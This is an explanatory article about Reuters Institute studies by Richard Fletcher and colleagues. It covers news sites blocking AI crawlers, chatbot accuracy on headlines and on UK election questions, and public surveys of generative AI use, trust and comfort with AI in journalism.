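Search engines and social networks send people to news sites, but a chatbot can answer their questions itself. Fletcher and his colleagues published four studies of generative AI in 2024. Only one was a public survey, and the others covered how news publishers were blocking AI companies from their sites and how well chatbots answered questions about the news.

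### Publishers and chatbots

AI companies use crawlers, programs that collect web pages, to gather training material and to look up answers to users' questions. A publisher can add an instruction against crawling to a file called robots.txt, though companies can choose whether to follow it. OpenAI explained in August 2023 how to block its crawlers, and Google did the same in September.

For *How many news websites block AI crawlers* (2024), Fletcher took the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries and checked their old robots.txt files in the Wayback Machine, which he had also used for his thesis. By the end of 2023, 48 per cent of the sites were blocking OpenAI and 24 per cent were blocking Google's AI crawler. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 79 per cent in the US to 20 per cent (only three of 15 sites) in both Mexico and Poland.

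When the Reuters Institute published the count in February 2024, Fletcher suggested several reasons why fewer sites blocked Google's AI crawler than OpenAI's. OpenAI's came out first, and ChatGPT was better known. Publishers may also have worried that blocking Google's AI crawler would hurt their place in its search results, even though Google uses a separate crawler for search.

By then he and his colleagues had collected data on how chatbots responded to requests for news. For the Reuters Institute's *‘I’m unable to’*, they asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard (now Gemini) for the top five headlines from each of 150 news sites in the same ten countries. They did this three times in January and February 2024 and compared the answers with screenshots of the homepages. They used a paid version of ChatGPT because the free version could not search the web.

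ChatGPT produced no news 54 per cent of the time and Bard 95 per cent, usually giving a message like the one in the title. Only 8 per cent of the headlines requested from ChatGPT matched one of the site's top five stories. In the seven countries the team examined more closely, another 30 per cent were real stories from the right outlet, but old or less prominent. About 3 per cent came from a different outlet, and another 3 per cent were too vague to match to any story. So ChatGPT rarely made up news in this test, but was a poor way to get the latest headlines.

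ChatGPT failed partly because some news sites blocked it. It returned no news for 86 per cent of requests about those sites, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But even when a site didn't block it, ChatGPT found a current top story only 20 per cent of the time. Fletcher told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that some people might be unable to get news from their preferred outlets through ChatGPT.

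The last of the four studies, *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks* (Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024), put 100 questions about the British general election to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity shortly before the vote on 4 July. The questions came from fact-checkers and election guides, so each had an answer the researchers could check. Gemini answered only ten, probably because Google had restricted what it could say about elections. Perplexity was right 83 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 78 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions.

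Some of the mistakes could have misled voters. In examples the Reuters Institute published, ChatGPT listed Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party, although he had resigned in May, and Perplexity named only one candidate correctly for a Welsh constituency. The researchers acknowledge that marking such answers is partly subjective, and that voters may have asked different questions. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so both chatbot tests are now mainly of historical interest.

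### Why study the public?

The first public survey appeared on 28 May 2024, before the election test. In *What Does the Public in Six Countries Think of Generative AI*, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) explain that they focused on the public because they believed its uptake and understanding of generative AI would help determine how the technology developed. Companies had promoted blockchain and virtual reality heavily, but few people had adopted them. Fletcher and Nielsen wanted to know whether generative AI would also see little use or become part of daily life, as search and social media had.

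Felix Simon, who had worked with them on the coronavirus panel, helped with the data analysis and co-authored the later surveys. The announcement of Simon and Fletcher's Oxford Internet Institute talk, *What Does the Public Think of Generative AI (in the News)?*, begins with the complaint that discussions of AI often overlook what audiences think of it.

These arguments support doing the research but don't explain why Fletcher personally took it up. In *Richard Fletcher on the Reuters Institute's research in 2024-25*, he also describes the AI project as part of the institute's programme without discussing his own reasons. But his biography in the 2024 survey report lists "the relationship between computer-based technologies and journalism" among his interests, a phrase that would also fit his work on SocialSensor a decade earlier.

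### Three years of surveys

YouGov has run the AI survey online each year, using quotas to select about 2,000 people per country. The 2024 and 2025 surveys covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway. Adding countries can change an average even if nobody's habits change, so the table uses only the original six.

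| Used generative AI in the past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any standalone AI system | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Use of AI for news tripled in two years, but the total number of users almost tripled as well. Dividing the bottom row by the top one suggests that about 17 per cent of weekly users got news from AI in 2024 and about 18 per cent in 2026. These figures are rough because the percentages are rounded, but there is little sign that the typical user has become more likely to use AI for news. The share of weekly users who used AI for information rose from about 61 to 75 per cent.

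According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), weekly use of generative AI roughly doubled in most of the six countries between 2024 and 2025, but in the US it rose only from 31 to 36 per cent. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that US use then jumped to 49 per cent. Use also varied by age. In 2025, 59 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

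"Getting information" includes several uses of AI. In 2026, 24 per cent of people in the original six countries had used AI in the past week to research a topic, 20 per cent to get advice and 18 per cent to answer factual questions. Simon also reports that people who use AI for information say they now use search engines less and, by a smaller margin, news less.

Many people also encounter AI without looking for it, much as they come across news on social media. Across the nine countries in 2026, 57 per cent had seen or used AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week. This incidental exposure is hard to measure in a survey because people have to notice that AI was involved. In 2024, Fletcher and Nielsen warned that respondents would probably think of products such as ChatGPT and overlook AI inside other services. They also cautioned that people may misremember,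 give answers that make them look good, or understand technical terms differently from experts.

The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report separately tracks the use of AI chatbots for news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, Amy Ross Arguedas's chapter in the 2026 report, reports that weekly use rose from 7 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026. Only 1 per cent of people called AI their main source of news. The Digital News Report covers many more countries than the AI survey, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

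Ross Arguedas found that, among people who used chatbots for news, 42 per cent had asked a follow-up question, 35 per cent had asked for the latest news, and 33 per cent had asked whether a source was reliable. Use was highest among people who already followed a lot of news.

She also asked how often people click through to the original story, a source of visitors that publishers depend on. Only 4 per cent of all respondents said they did so always or often from chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. But only 9 per cent of people in those 27 markets used chatbots for news at all, so that is roughly four in ten of those who did. This is surprisingly high, and may be partly because people overstate how often they check sources.

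### Trust

How much people trust AI depends heavily on who they are and which AI they are asked about. In 2025, 29 per cent of respondents trusted ChatGPT, 18 per cent trusted Gemini, and 12 per cent trusted Microsoft's Copilot, the same share as Meta AI. According to passages from the report quoted by Alexander (2026) in *How people use AI in 2026*, the 2026 averages across nine countries were 37 per cent for ChatGPT, 27 per cent for Gemini, 18 per cent for Copilot and 13 per cent for Claude.

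A low score can mean that few people know the product, which the institute considers the main reason most AI systems scored low. Comparing trust with distrust is more informative. In 2026, more people trusted than distrusted each of those four systems, while slightly more people distrusted than trusted DeepSeek, Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and Grok.

Among people aged 18 to 24 in the original six countries, ChatGPT's net trust score (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) fell by 13 points in 2026. They still trusted it more than people over 45 did.

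People who use AI for a particular purpose mostly trust it for that purpose. Simon reports that 75 per cent of those who had used it to answer factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76 per cent of those who had used it for advice and 72 per cent of those who had used it for news. We can infer little about the wider public from these figures, since people who distrust AI are less likely to use it.

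Only 20 per cent of respondents in the Digital News Report trusted news from chatbots (44 per cent of users and 17 per cent of non-users). The figure for users is well below Simon's 72 per cent, but the two surveys cover different countries, and people may also trust the answers they have received themselves more than chatbots' news in general.

Simon argues that trust doesn't seem central to why people rely on AI. In 2026, 64 per cent of users said they used it because it was a faster and easier way to get an answer, and 56 per cent because they could interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21 per cent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources, but someone who thinks AI is about as reliable as a search engine would have no reason to choose that answer.

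Ross Arguedas gives trust a larger role. She found that people used chatbots more in countries where trust in them for news was higher, and that this relationship was much closer than for social media. She suggests that using a chatbot for news is still a deliberate choice, whereas people often come across news on social media whether they trust it or not. Both researchers could be right, since people may need some trust before they try a chatbot, then keep using it because it's quick. Using chatbots may also build trust, and these surveys can't separate that effect from the effect of trust on use.

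Half of the people who had seen AI answers in search engines in 2025 said they trusted them. In *3 key findings from new report on generative AI use*, Nielsen (2025) noted that these answers had higher net trust scores than any standalone tool, and added that such surveys measure whether people trust something, not whether they should.

### The comfort gap

People are much less comfortable with journalists handing their work to AI. In 2025, the survey asked how comfortable they were with news made in four ways:

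| How the news is made | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly by a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a human | 62% |

The researchers call this difference between AI-led and human-led news the "comfort gap", and it appears in every country and demographic group. The gap is 50 percentage points between the two ends of the scale. Comfort with entirely human-made news had risen by four points since 2024. Simon's 2026 article describes public attitudes to AI in journalism as persistent, even though far more people were using AI themselves.

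Someone can ask a chatbot to explain a BBC story and still want a journalist to have written it. Comfort with AI in journalism also depends on the task. In 2025, 55 per cent of respondents were comfortable with journalists using it to correct spelling and grammar, and 53 per cent with using it for translation. Only 26 per cent were comfortable with using it to create a realistic image where no photograph exists, and 19 per cent with artificial presenters or authors.

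People's comfort with AI-made news also depends on its subject. In 2024, Fletcher and Nielsen asked about news made mostly by AI with some human oversight. More people were comfortable than uncomfortable with it for fashion (by 7 percentage points) and sport (by 5), but more were uncomfortable with it for international affairs (by 21) and politics (by 33).

In 2025, only 33 per cent of people thought journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it. Among people who strongly trusted the news, 57 per cent thought so, compared with 19 per cent of those who strongly distrusted it. Doubt about these checks may help explain why adding a human overseer raises comfort by only nine points, although the survey didn't test that.

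On balance, people also expect AI to make news cheaper to produce and more up to date, but less trustworthy. In 2025, those who expected it to make news cheaper to produce outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 39 percentage points. The margin was 22 points for more up to date and 19 points for less trustworthy.

### Expectations for life and society

The surveys also cover AI outside journalism. In four of the six countries surveyed in 2025, more people expected generative AI to make their own lives better than worse. Pessimists about its effect on society clearly outnumbered optimists in three countries, including the US. Women were less likely than men to expect benefits for themselves or for society.

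On average, 29 per cent of respondents expected AI to improve their dealings with different organisations, and 22 per cent expected it to make them worse. More respondents were optimistic than pessimistic about healthcare, science and search engines, but the reverse was true for news media, government and especially politicians and political parties. In 2024, about half of respondents trusted scientists and healthcare professionals to use generative AI responsibly, and fewer than a third trusted politicians, social media companies or the news media to do so.

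In 2024, between a third and a half of respondents chose a middle option or said they didn't know when asked about AI's impact. So even when optimists or pessimists lead by a few points, a large group may not have made up their minds.

The key findings of the 2024 and 2025 reports don't cover whether people fear that AI will cause a catastrophe or how they think governments should regulate it. In the introduction to their 2024 report, Fletcher and Nielsen describe much of the talk about AI as hype. They say most of this hype is salesmanship, but some consists of "wildly pessimistic warnings about possible future risks" that might distract from existing problems. They don't identify these warnings or argue against any of them.
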